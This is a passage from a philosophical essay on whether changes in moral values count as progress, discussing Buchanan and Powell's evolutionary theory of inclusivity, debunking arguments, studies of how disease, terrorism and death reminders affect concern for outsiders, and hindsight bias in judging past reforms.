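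A second session would fix some of this. The researchers could show the 60 participants the winning values for the abortion question, ask what those values leave out, and publish a reply to each objection. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card would see that the winning value in her part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own relationship with her faith and her own conscience. She might agree that it is wiser than hers, or object that it gives up what she was trying to defend.

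## Can an evolutionary account of morality tell progress from change?

Giving people a hearing does little good if the listeners have already decided that those people don't count. Buchanan and Powell, two philosophers who draw on evolutionary biology, try to explain when people widen their moral concern to include strangers and when they narrow it again. Even if they are right about the causes, their explanation may not show that the wider concern is better.

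### Ten kinds of progress

Buchanan and Powell start from examples of moral progress, such as the decline of slavery, the end of the cruellest punishments and better treatment of some animals, and sort them into ten types. Many philosophers instead define moral progress first and then look for examples.

| Type of progress | One of their examples |
|---|---|
| Better compliance with valid norms | People take the rule against killing to heart and apply it to strangers |
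| Better moral concepts | People form the idea of natural rights, which don't depend on any law |
| Better understanding of the virtues | Honour comes to mean integrity instead of answering insults with violence |
| Better motivation | People feel sympathy for those outside their own family and group |
| Better moral reasoning | Doctors weigh a patient's autonomy as well as the patient's good |
| Removal of invalid norms | People stop condemning interracial marriage |
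| Adoption of valid norms | People start condemning duels |
| Better understanding of moral standing | Abolitionists recognise Africans as moral equals |
| Better understanding of morality itself | People stop treating morality as a bargain among those who can help or harm one another |
| Better understanding of justice | People accept that they owe something to later generations |

Moody-Adams would explain much of this as a deeper grasp of concepts people already had. Buchanan and Powell reply that she never explains how to tell a deeper grasp of an old concept from a new one. So people judging from the inside would need to back up the claim that they "only came to understand justice better."

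Most of the book concerns inclusivity, which it argues may be the most important type of moral progress. But it also argues that widening the circle of concern is not always progress. People who gave a sacred object moral standing, and sacrificed human interests to it, would have widened the circle by mistake. Concern for strangers can also grow until people neglect those close to them.

They therefore use only examples that liberals of different kinds would all accept. The two towns are not such an example. Open hiring is more inclusive than family hiring, but the typology does not settle whether the first town corrected an injustice or began to neglect its own people.

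### Norms that people are better off without

In a 2017 paper, which they reworked as a chapter of the book, Buchanan and Powell discuss "de-moralization", in which people stop thinking a kind of behaviour is wrong. They call it proper when the old norm was invalid, as they think the norm against homosexuality was. It can also go badly wrong, as when many Germans under the Nazis came to see cruelty to Jews as permissible.

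A harmful norm can last for several reasons. It may have been useful once, as codes of honour were in places without police. It may benefit a powerful minority. Or people may be afraid to give it up first, as with foot-binding, when a family that stopped risked leaving its daughter unmarried.

The long life of a norm is therefore poor evidence that it is a good one.

Conservatives often reply that an old norm may have a use nobody has noticed, and that the parts of a society are so closely connected that removing one norm can cause the rest to break down. Buchanan and Powell answer that if societies were that fragile, they could never have adapted by small changes, and conservatives would lose their reason for thinking that inherited norms are well adapted.

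This defeats only the extreme version of the worry, and Buchanan and Powell accept a moderate one. Suppose a society condemns unmarried women who have children and leaves them poor and without help. The norm is cruel to those who break it, but Buchanan and Powell allow that it might still protect women as a class over the long run. Whether dropping it would be progress then depends on predictions that people can easily get wrong.

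Buchanan and Powell's solution is to try changes on a small scale, for instance by allowing same-sex marriage in a few places before others follow. Opponents predicted that it would damage the institution of marriage, and Buchanan and Powell say it did not. People who changed their minds for this reason can justify the change by citing a failed prediction instead of their new value. But this test relies on experience, much as Anderson's account does, and draws little from evolutionary theory. It also can't test the view of someone who objects to same-sex marriage because he believes God forbids it, since he may have made no prediction.

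### Why they reject a single standard

A definition of progress that covered all ten types would make it much easier to confirm that a change is progress, but Buchanan and Powell don't think anyone has such a definition. Some utilitarians try to derive all of morality from the principle of maximising well-being, and some followers of Kant from rational agency, but nobody has completed either derivation. Kitcher's appeal to morality's original function leaves out some types of progress.

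A fixed list of correct norms would also fail because people today have the same biases as earlier generations and would probably put mistakes on it too. Buchanan and Powell think this holds even if there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, because people would still have to discover them.

They also reject measuring progress by the distance to an ideal society, using a dilemma from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If the ideal is similar to people's own society, they can judge it fairly well, but it probably reflects their prejudices. If it is very different, they can't know whether it would work, whether its inhabitants would flourish, or whether anyone could reach it by decent means.

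They prefer smaller improvements on the present. The risk is that small reforms leave deep injustices in place. They think this risk is acceptable where disadvantaged people get a serious hearing and society tolerates bold experiments in living.

Buchanan and Powell call their conception pluralistic, because it allows several kinds of progress that don't reduce to one, and provisional, because later generations may correct the list. They also call it dynamic, because the requirements for progress could become stricter. Britain abolished slavery in its empire without a war, while the United States did so only through a civil war that killed around 700,000 combatants. If peaceful reform became common enough, people might one day call a change progress only if they had achieved it by decent means.

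This modesty is sensible, but the circularity problem then applies to the idea of progress itself. A society that revises its idea of progress will probably approve of the revision, just as each town approved of its new way of hiring. People still need a way to tell a better idea of progress from a merely different one.

Buchanan and Powell answer that people make more reliable moral judgements when they have good factual information, hear opposing views, know how norms have changed before, and take precautions against predictable biases. Like Anderson, they think great inequality is one of the worst sources of bias.

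They illustrate this with a letter that Alexis de Tocqueville quoted in *Democracy in America*. A French aristocrat before the Revolution writes to her daughter as a loving grandmother, then mentions that the authorities have tortured a local tax protester to death and hanged thirteen others. She approves, because it will teach people not to throw stones into their governors' gardens. She seems to have had plenty of sympathy, but her social position kept her from feeling it for her neighbours.

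A more troublesome condition of Buchanan and Powell's is that people can best judge whether the spread of human rights is progress in a society that already respects those rights sufficiently. A critic will say that this lets only people who already accept those rights judge. By the same logic, people in the second town could insist that nobody can appreciate family loyalty without having lived by it.

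Their reply is fair when the dispute is about what people can do, because a society finds that out only by letting them try, as with girls and mathematics. It is weaker when the dispute is about what people are owed, because living with a right tends to make people value it whether or not they should.

### The water flea

The causal part of the theory begins with a dispute about human nature. Buchanan and Powell explain that, on the standard evolutionary account, early humans lived in small bands that had to cooperate to hunt dangerous animals such as mammoths. Bands that shared the meat and punished cheats did better than bands that didn't. Since bands also fought one another, the morality that spread was generous to insiders and hostile to outsiders.

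Some writers conclude that evolution has fixed a tribal morality in humans, and that attempts to widen people's moral concern much further will fail. Buchanan and Powell, who call these writers "evoconservatives", object that many people already accept duties to strangers who can do nothing for them, and even to animals, and that the standard evolutionary account doesn't explain why.

Their alternative, first set out in *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016), compares people with water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so fleas in safe water do better without it. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic, meaning that it evolved to develop differently in different conditions.

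Buchanan and Powell think tribal morality is like the armour. Early humans met some outsiders who spread disease, competed for food or attacked them, and others who offered trade, marriage partners or alliances. Groups that treated every stranger as an enemy missed those opportunities, and groups that trusted everyone were open to attack. Groups that could adjust how they treated strangers did better than either, so that capacity spread.

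On this hypothesis, children who pick up many signs of threat from outsiders tend to develop a morality that favours their own group. When there are few such signs, a more inclusive morality can develop. Buchanan and Powell add that the mechanism may work by degrees rather than being simply on or off, since people can be inclusive in some ways and not in others.

Unlike fleas, people can learn about a threat from what others tell them. A child can grow up believing that the people across the river carry disease without ever meeting one of them. A false belief in a threat can therefore have the same effect as a real threat, and leaders who gain from fear have a reason to spread such beliefs.

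Safety also doesn't produce an inclusive morality by itself. Buchanan and Powell think people need new ideas and arguments, and institutions, such as markets and the rule of law, that let them deal peacefully with strangers. During the campaign against slavery, Britain was richer and more secure than it had ever been, and it had many readers and a government that responded to public opinion. Abolitionists used these advantages to arrange speaking tours for former slaves, circulate drawings of conditions on slave ships and supply clergymen with ready-made sermons.

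Buchanan and Powell hypothesize that inclusive morality is a luxury good, meaning that it becomes widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of early human life. It can shrink if those conditions return or people come to believe they have returned. In a later chapter, Buchanan and Powell say the trend towards inclusion is not inevitable and perhaps not even probable.

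Some of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people from societies with developed markets made fairer offers than people from societies without them. This counts against a fixed tribal morality, though it concerns the effect of markets and not of threat, which other experiments and surveys have examined. The historical timing also fits, since large reforms for slaves and animals came after productivity began to climb in eighteenth-century Britain, but much else changed in those years.

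The hypothesis also leaves out an important case, the oppression of women. Cofnas (2019) points out in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* that men oppressed women because they had more power and could ignore what women wanted, not because they thought women carried disease or were about to attack. Sauer makes a different criticism in *Butchering Benevolence*, arguing that Buchanan and Powell still concede too much to the evoconservatives.

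### What the theory can certify

Suppose the hypothesis is right, and apply it to the towns. The first grows rich and safe through trade, and its employers begin to hire strangers. The second suffers raids and cholera, and its people close ranks around their families. The theory explains both changes equally well, but it doesn't show that either town improved, just as the biology of water fleas doesn't show that a flea without armour is better than one with it.

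Buchanan and Powell don't claim that an evolutionary account can tell moral progress from change. They count greater inclusivity as progress before they explain it, so that judgment comes from the moral views they started with.

The theory suggests that people can check whether the threat that changed their values was real. If the people of a town shut out strangers because they believed the strangers had brought cholera, and the disease had come from the town's own well, they changed for a reason they would reject. The same check can count against inclusion, since a town might open its gates because its people wrongly believed that raids had ended.

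Fear may also make people think badly. Buchanan and Powell cite research that links hostility to outsiders with closed-mindedness, dogmatism and fear of uncertainty. If threat makes people worse at examining their own values, then the values they adopt in safety deserve more trust. That would be a reason to prefer the first town's change without assuming that inclusion is good. But the link doesn't show that threat causes the bad thinking, and safety can distort judgement too, since people who have never lived through a raid may not understand what solidarity is for.

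### A liberal's list?

Buchanan and Powell's examples of norms that people were right to drop include the bans on profit-seeking, premarital sex and masturbation, and the duty to die "for king and country". A socialist, a devout Catholic and an army officer would each reject at least one of these examples. Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that they take these cases for granted because they assume a broadly liberal point of view.

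They could fairly say that every theory has to start somewhere. Chemists began with lumps of metal that everyone called gold and later found that some weren't gold. But chemists could test the lumps in a way that didn't depend on who had collected them. If the only test of the list is how well it fits liberal values, the theory can't give liberals a reason to think that becoming liberal was progress.

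Calling the list provisional helps only if non-liberals can get something removed from it. Buchanan and Powell's conditions for reliable judgement allow for this, since they include hearing views that others have excluded. But they also include discussion on equal terms, which is a liberal value, though many non-liberals share it.

The objection is also much stronger against some items than others. Conservatives, socialists and liberals now reach the same judgement about slavery from different starting points, but they do not agree about premarital sex.

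### Does the explanation undermine the values?

A man who learns that he trusts his bank only because a hypnotist told him to has lost his reason for trusting it, even if the bank is sound. In what philosophers call a debunking argument, a belief loses its justification if the process that produced it had nothing to do with whether it was true. An evolutionary explanation of inclusive values might therefore undermine our justification for holding them.

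Cofnas argues against the philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks societies have moved towards liberal values because people are discovering moral truths. Cofnas thinks people move towards these values out of self-interest, because most people dislike being bullied by the powerful. Hunter-gatherers overthrew their dominant males and shared food as equals. Farming brought back hierarchy, and majorities have since pushed against it whenever they could.

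Self-interest doesn't explain why people care about the mistreatment of others, so Cofnas attributes this concern to empathy. As governments got better at keeping the peace, people encountered less violence, became more sensitive to it and felt more empathy for its victims. Cofnas argues that empathy evolved because it helped animals aid their relatives and others who might return the favour, so it is not a guide to moral truth.

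One of Cofnas's cases is Bett, an enslaved woman later called Elizabeth Freeman. In 1780 she heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the colonists failed to see that equality applied to their slaves if they had discovered a truth about it. He thinks self-interest explains both their failure and her lawsuit.

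He may be right about her motive, but a belief can serve someone's interests and still be true. Self-interest gave Freeman a reason to notice what the words implied, and a court that did not share that interest agreed with her. Suspicion is much better justified when only those who gain from a belief accept it.

Empathy is also more informative than Cofnas allows. A slaveholder who feels the grief of a mother whose child he has sold has learned something true about her. Cofnas is right that empathy can't prove her grief ought to matter to him, but most people already think the grief of at least some mothers matters.

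Cofnas concludes that the worldwide movement towards liberal values is no evidence that they are true, though he doesn't claim to have shown that they are mistaken. Hopster (2019) strengthens this point in *Explaining historical moral convergence* by arguing that the societies involved did not reach their values independently. Campaigns against slavery, racism and sexism borrowed from one another, and countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a war they had all lived through. Agreement among societies that copied each other is weak evidence, just as ten newspapers printing the same agency report give their readers only one source.

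Hopster also sees a role for reasoning, in the demand that people treat like cases alike. In an example he borrows, a dog owner who is appalled by dog fighting has to explain to a vegetarian friend why factory farming is any different. If he can't, and gives up factory-farmed meat, he can justify the change by a conviction he already held. This is one of the better reasons someone judging from the inside can have. But he could also become consistent by no longer objecting to dog fighting, and Hopster accepts that the demand for consistency can make people less inclusive.

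Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of Cofnas's story but draws a different conclusion. The story is damaging if moral truths are independent of what anyone wants. But some philosophers, in a tradition going back to Thomas Hobbes, hold that moral truths are about what would best serve people's own ends in the long run, including ends that come from sympathy. If they are right, self-interest is a fairly good guide to morality. Arvan argues that freeing oppressed people benefits them and, in the end, their oppressors too, because oppressed people tend to revolt.

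Arvan's claim about oppressors is doubtful, since many slaveholders died rich and peacefully. His view also makes the moral standing of animals, which can't revolt, depend on whether people happen to sympathise with them. Buchanan and Powell would see a danger in this, because they count it as progress that people stopped basing moral standing on the power to help or harm. Still, people whose values have changed can use part of Arvan's idea without accepting his theory of moral truth, by asking whether the new arrangement serves the aims they had before.

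The debunking arguments don't support a return to the old values. If safety makes people inclusive whether or not inclusion is right, the same is true of fear and tribalism. People who learn this about themselves still have to look for reasons for their values that don't depend on how frightened they were.

### Ideology and the people who object

Buchanan and Powell (2019), in *Précis of the Evolution of Moral Progress*, stress that culture works on evolved psychology in ways that can advance, block or reverse progress. One of these ways is ideology, which their 2018 book compares to an immune system because it keeps out ideas that could upset existing arrangements, whether those arrangements benefit everyone or only an elite.

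Buchanan returned to the subject in *Our Moral Fate* (2020), a book about the evolutionary roots of tribalism. He argues that morality centrally involves equals exchanging reasons, and that tribalists reject this by labeling outsiders as incapable of reasoning.

This suggests that people can ask, without first deciding whether their new value is right, whether it gives them a ready-made excuse for ignoring anyone who objects. In the first town, reformers might answer the old people who can no longer find jobs for their grandchildren, or dismiss them as too backward to understand. The question is as awkward for liberals as for anyone else, since someone who blames every objection to open hiring on bigotry or false consciousness has also protected his view from correction.

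But people can hold a good value in a closed-minded way. Many abolitionists, who were right about slavery, must have thought slaveholders were beyond reasoning with.

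## Do people keep their inclusive values when they feel threatened?

Buchanan and Powell expect inclusive morality to shrink when people are in danger or believe they are. If so, someone might call an inclusive value wiser when she feels safe and a protective one wiser when she feels threatened, judging from the inside both times. Which judgement she should trust depends partly on how, and how much, threat changes people's concern for outsiders.

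### Disease or bad government?

Some researchers, of whom Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill are the best known, think that infectious disease makes people keep to their own group, because strangers may carry germs that locals can't resist. *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems* recounts that in 2008 Fincher and colleagues reported that countries with more infectious disease were more collectivist, even after allowing for wealth, inequality and population density. People in collectivist societies draw a sharper line between their own group and outsiders.

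Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences*, tested this against another explanation. Where courts, hospitals and police work badly, people may have only relatives and friends to rely on, so it makes sense to favour them. The study compared up to 121 countries on three measures of in-group preference. One measure draws partly on a survey that asked business executives whether senior jobs go to the best qualified or to relatives, the question that divides the two towns.

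At first both explanations fitted the data. Depending on the measure, in-group preference had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.64 with disease and −0.52 to −0.74 with effective government (0 means no match, and 1 or −1 a perfect match). But neighbouring countries share much of their history, so Germany and Austria, for example, are not independent pieces of evidence. When Hruschka and Henrich allowed for world region, the link with disease was no longer statistically significant on any of the three measures, while the link with government held on all of them.

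They also tried to work out which caused which. Stronger in-group preference did not predict worse government over the next thirteen years, which counts against the idea that favouring relatives ruins institutions, at least over that period. They got similar results when they looked at how many early European settlers died in each colony, since colonisers built better institutions where they could survive. This second check is weaker because many settlers died of disease, which, on the rival account, affects in-group preference directly.

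The disease hypothesis still has some support. Murray, Schaller and Suedfeld (2013), in *Pathogens and Politics*, found that parasites predict authoritarian rule even in traditional small-scale societies, where the quality of a modern state can't explain the link. But authoritarian rule is not the same as indifference to outsiders, and *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems* found that epidemics and natural disasters did not predict collectivism.

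The evidence closest to Buchanan and Powell's claim about childhood comes from the United States. In the 1960s and 1970s, states with more infections were more conservative, but the link weakened from the 1980s. In *Political Attitudes and Disease Threat*, Brown, Walasek and colleagues (2023) studied 45,000 Facebook users and found the link only among those over 40. This fits the idea that growing up around disease shapes people for life, but older people may simply have kept the politics that was common in their state when they were young.

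### Reminders of death

Experiments can show whether threat changes people's values, provided the threat is real enough to matter. Psychologists have most often used reminders of death as the threat. According to terror management theory, reminding people that they will die makes them cling to their own culture and think worse of its critics. In a typical experiment, some participants write briefly about their own death and others about toothache, and then everyone rates one essay that praises their country and one that criticises it.

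*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed at least 643 of these studies. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, cite an earlier estimate that the average effect was 0.82 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). On that estimate, a typical person who had thought about death would score higher than about 79% of those who had not.

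Sætrevik and Sjåstad tested the effects of reminding people of death in two experiments, one with 101 students in Norway and one with 784 Americans online, and fixed their analysis in advance. They found no effect on patriotism in either experiment. The reminders also did not change how participants said they would share an imaginary lottery prize with people closer to them and further from them, a question partly inspired by the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of a widening moral circle.

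A much larger replication also failed. In Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff's *Many Labs 4*, 21 American laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments with more than 2,200 people. About half followed detailed advice from the original researchers and the others worked out the design themselves, but neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, and the data were compatible with no difference. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most ways of analysing the results count against the effect.

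One of the original researchers had said beforehand that they would not run the study in the months around Donald Trump's election in 2016. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates.

Thinking about death for a few minutes seems to bring death-related thoughts to mind, according to *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, 2025), which tested this in 22 laboratories across 11 countries. That finding does not show whether those thoughts change how people treat outsiders. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* pooled 64 estimates and suggests that the result depends on which social norm people have in mind, so a reminder of death might even make people more tolerant if they are thinking about tolerance. That effect was 0.34 standard deviations, and it shrank after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals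 to print positive results.

So death reminders are a poor way to study threat. We can learn little from their failure about people who are really in danger, or who think a particular group has endangered them.

### Before and after an attack

Terrorist attacks are a better test because they cause real fear and come without warning. If a survey is under way when an attack happens, the people who answer just before it should be much like those who answer just after.

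Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* pooled 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. The correlation between terrorism and hostility to outsiders was 0.126. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), this would move someone who felt neutral about illegal immigrants from 50 to about 43. The correlation was 0.167 in studies that compared people at one time, but only about 0.09, or a move of about five points, in experiments and in studies that followed opinion around an event. When at least a day passed between the threat and the question, it was 0.062. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 11 of the 326 studies, so the true effects may be smaller still.

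*Boosting Belligerence* (Van de Vyver, Houston and colleagues, 2016) compared national surveys from before and after the London bombings of July 2005, with 2,031 respondents in all. After the attack, people on the left were more loyal to Britain, more hostile to Muslims and immigrants, and less supportive of equality for all groups, by about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale. People on the right hardly changed, and the two sides no longer differed on loyalty or equality.

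One question in these surveys came especially close to measuring moral concern for outsiders. It asked how much people wanted everyone to be treated justly, "even people I do not know". Answers did not change significantly. A single question may be too crude to detect a small change, or people may have kept the principle but stopped applying it to some of the people it covers.

Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez compared the 2017 and 2019 attacks at London Bridge in *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?* Both attacks happened during election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that matched their views to the parties. In the three days after the attacks, support for restricting immigration rose by about 0.1 standard deviations in 2017 and slightly less in 2019. Opposition to accepting refugees from war-torn countries rose particularly sharply.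 The effects lasted up to two weeks, when the data ended.

But surveys elsewhere have found no such rise. Giani (2020), in *Fear without Prejudice in the Shadow of Jihadist Threat*, studied nine attacks that happened during European Social Survey interviews in six countries, including France, Russia and Israel. Among about 12,000 respondents, those interviewed in the two weeks after an attack wanted more protection from the state, but they were no more prejudiced against migrants of other ethnic groups, and if anything slightly less. Peri, Rees and Smith (2023), in *Terrorism and political attitudes*, used the same survey and also found little sign that fatal attacks changed national attitudes to immigration.

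Giani's estimate is precise enough to be hard to reconcile with even the small rise in London. The results may differ because the studies covered different countries or asked different questions, since the British website asked about specific policies. According to *Online and Offline Effects of Terror Attacks on Public Opinion*, a 2025 conference abstract, studies of online discussion suggest that ethnic insults increase after attacks, even though surveys show no consistent change. Attacks may lead people who are already hostile to express it more, without making many more people hostile.

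A single frightening event seems to have little or no effect on concern for outsiders. The differences between secure and insecure countries are far larger, but those countries differ in many other ways too. Neither kind of evidence tests Buchanan and Powell's main claim, which is about people who grow up among signs of threat. The attack studies cover only days or weeks, and the comparisons between countries don't follow individuals through their lives.

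### Which judgement should count?

People may give different answers in safety and in danger without contradicting themselves. The moral graph records which value is wiser in a given context, and danger can be part of the context. For example, the people of a port can welcome travellers in ordinary years and make them wait outside the walls during a plague without changing their values.

There is a conflict only if she judges the same situation differently because of how she feels. Suppose a family from across the river asks to settle in her town. In a calm week, she thinks welcoming them is wiser. A week later, after people with no connection to the family bomb a distant city, she thinks looking after one's own is wiser.

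One answer is that people should trust the judgements they make when calm, because fear distorts judgement. Some evidence supports this. Arin and Khalil's large survey in four European countries found that past terror attacks had made people's estimates of the share of Muslims and immigrants less accurate. Godefroidt found that terrorism was also correlated with hostility to groups that had no particular association with the attackers (0.087, against 0.153 for closely associated groups). An attack is not evidence about a group that had nothing to do with it, so at least that part of the reaction looks like a mistake.

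The other answer is that fear can make people notice things that safe people overlook. Giani suggests that people who fear for themselves, and not just for their country, become cautious, look for information and avoid antagonising other groups. Fear rose most in the regions where the attacks took place, and prejudice seemed to fall most there, although only about 540 respondents lived in those regions and the fall could be due to chance.

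Hruschka and Henrich's explanation also supports this answer. If people favour their relatives because the courts and hospitals don't work, they aren't making a mistake. They know what happens to someone without a family, which a person with good insurance may have forgotten. Always giving more weight to judgements made in safety would in practice favour the judgements of the rich, who are safe more often. When people in the second town say that family loyalty got them through the raids, we shouldn't dismiss their view just because they were frightened at the time.

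The choice between these answers should depend on whether her fear gives her information about the situation she is judging. The bombing is not evidence about the family across the river, and she would probably be embarrassed to give it as a reason for turning them away, so her calm judgement should count here. If the family had come from a town with cholera, her fear would be a response to something relevant, and a calm judgement that ignored the cholera would be worse.

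Frightened people may overestimate a danger and safe people may underestimate it, so researchers could also give both groups the same accurate facts and see whether they still disagree. If they then agree, the disagreement was about the facts, and their informed judgement is the one to trust. If they don't agree, they may be weighing safety against openness differently, and we can't tell from the evidence on threat which group is right.

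Judgements don't deserve more weight just because people made them in safety. An inclusive value is better supported if people still call it wiser when they face a danger they understand, and a protective value is better supported if people still call it wiser after the danger has passed. This test is useful to someone judging from the inside because either value could fail it.

### Asking for the wiser value under threat

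An exercise like the moral graph trial could measure how much fear changes these judgements. Researchers could write pairs of equally persuasive stories about the same situation, with a person moving from a protective value to an inclusive one in the first story and the other way in the second. The stories should name particular groups, because the London surveys suggest that people may keep a general principle while turning against some of the people it covers.

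Frightening the participants is hard, because reminders of death don't work reliably and it would be wrong to scare people about a real minority. It would be better to keep the exercise running for months and, if an attack happens, compare answers from the days before and after it, as Germann and colleagues did with their website. Half the participants could also read accurate information about the danger before answering. The researchers could then question the same people again some weeks later, and ask those who had changed their minds why.

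This would take many more people than the original trial. Suppose an attack moves judgements by 0.1 standard deviations, as the London Bridge attack did. If opinion on a story is evenly divided, that changes the share who say yes by about five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need nearly 1,600 answers to that story from before the attack and as many from after it. The trial collected at most about 15 answers per arrow.

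A change of five points wouldn't reverse an arrow that 80% of people support, but it could reverse one that 52% support. A developer who collected answers in the week after an attack might therefore get a somewhat different graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues report no test of this kind in their trial, and none of these threat studies asked people which of two values was wiser. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's lottery question came closest, but it asked people how they would share a prize, not which way of sharing was wiser.

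## Do past changes look like progress only because we live after them?

People judge past changes knowing which side won, and this can distort their judgement as much as fear can. Historians call one form of the mistake Whig history. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) complained that many historians sided with the Whigs, the English party that championed Parliament and Protestantism. He said they praise revolutions "provided they have been successful" and turn the past into "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". According to the American Historical Association, his main targets were grand narratives about the growth of personal liberty and parliamentary authority.

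The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave an extreme example of this kind of story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described freedom developing through four stages of world history, the last of which reached its height in Prussia, where he lived.

Haughton, a historian at Cambridge, argues that Butterfield still had an open-ended idea of progress, in which it comes from the interaction between opposing parties. If progress does happen this way, a history that leaves out the losers' reasons leaves out part of how the improvement happened.

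### Random drift would look like progress too

In his 2025 blog post *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines that a culture's morality consists of 26 values, each between −1 and +1, which shift at random over time. Every generation would still tend to think the past was worse, because it would judge the past by the values it happened to hold.

Suppose each of 26 values moves up or down at random by 0.1 per generation. The average squared distance between a past society's values and today's then grows by 26 × 0.1² = 0.26 with each generation between them. A society four generations back is typically about 1.0 away from us, and one sixteen generations back about 2.0 away. Reading history forwards, we would see societies move steadily closer to our own values over the centuries, even though the changes were random.

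Schwitzgebel points out that real progress should look different from random drift. With real progress, societies with good values should tend to keep them, and societies far from those values should tend to move towards them, in many different cultures. Random drift would go in both directions. But drift can keep going one way for centuries, so he thinks comparing cultures would tell us more than studying the history of one. A reader suggested to him that capitalism might also push societies in one direction without making them morally better. And since societies copy each other, as Hopster stressed, a worldwide trend may include far fewer independent cases than it seems to.

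### Knowing how it turned out

Whig history concerns how people evaluate the past, whereas hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning how something turned out, to think it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of them were given a false one. All the students then estimated from the description how likely each outcome had been.

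Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while students who thought the British had won gave them 57%. The first group gave the Gurkhas a 21% chance, while students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave them 38%. In all 24 such comparisons across the events and groups, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it more likely than students who knew no outcome did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

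Fischhoff next told 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. The gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess the answers of others who didn't know the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points.

Students' beliefs about who had won also changed which facts they thought mattered. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point relevance scale, students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

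Hindsight bias is probably smaller in general than these numbers suggest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of only 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to repeat the original study, lists one success and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, *Hindsight Bias*, had 431 participants in Brazil and found 0.12. The other also studied depression and reports its result in nearly the same words, so the two may not be independent. People can also correct themselves to some extent. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found that estimates came back down when people gave a hindsight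 judgement first and a foresight judgement afterwards.

Outcomes affect moral judgements too. In Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer's *Moral Hindsight* (2017), 731 Americans each judged one of six hard decisions, such as whether a government may grow genetically modified maize to prevent famine when it might harm people's health and wildlife. Compared with participants who didn't know the outcome, those who learned that the harm had occurred judged the decision less permissible, and those who learned that it had not occurred judged it more permissible. The shift appeared only among participants who said that weighing costs against benefits mattered most to them. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 people, which also found that a harmful outcome made people think the harm had been more likely all along.

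Reformers whose cause went well will therefore tend to seem wiser than they were, and reformers whose cause went badly will seem more reckless.

### Choosing the heroes first

Kitcher starts from three model cases (abolition, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love), looks for what the people behind them did right, and arrives at his ideal conversation. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* quotes his advice to "focus only on the heroes". Jaeggi also relies on clear cases. According to Fuerstein, she wants her standard to give the right verdict on them, and one of her examples is the end of American slavery. Anderson, and Buchanan and Powell, also rely heavily on abolition.

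If philosophers discard every moral theory that implies slavery was acceptable, all the theories that are left will imply it was wrong, even if they are mistaken about other moral questions. Abolition therefore can't be used to test the remaining theories.

With only three model cases, it is also easy to find a meaningless pattern. Suppose a philosopher considers forty features that a campaign might have, such as religious leaders, mass petitions or a large role for women, and each occurs in half of all campaigns, good and bad. Each feature then has a 1/8 chance of appearing in all three model cases, so about five of the forty will do so by luck. The problem is worse in reality because these three movements learned from one another and are more alike than unrelated campaigns would be.

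Hindsight makes the pattern seem more convincing. Fischhoff's students who believed the British had won thought the officers' caution mattered. Similarly, a philosopher who knows that the abolitionists won may find their sympathetic arguments more important than the naval and commercial interests of the time. Philosophers also learn most of their history from books. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight, found that biased authors write more distorted accounts, and that reading one can increase the reader's own hindsight bias. Fischhoff warned that people test their theories about the past very weakly when they underestimate how surprising it was.

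There is a good defence of starting from clear cases. Lowe (2019), in *The Study of Moral Revolutions as Naturalized Moral Epistemology*, argues that inquirers always need some minimal idea of what they are looking for, or they would not recognise it when they found it. He proposes starting with moral beliefs that we independently judge to deserve our confidence, then studying how people came to hold them. Benedict Lane adds in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* that the clearest cases partly fix what "moral progress" means. If someone called the return of slavery moral progress, we would doubt that they understood the phrase.

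The defence is right that a theory that approved of slavery should be rejected. But passing that check is only weak support for a theory. A doctor who has examined only sick patients can't say which of their shared symptoms are signs of the disease, because she doesn't know how many healthy people have them too. Similarly, Kitcher's model cases are all campaigns that largely won, and he would need to look at campaigns that didn't.

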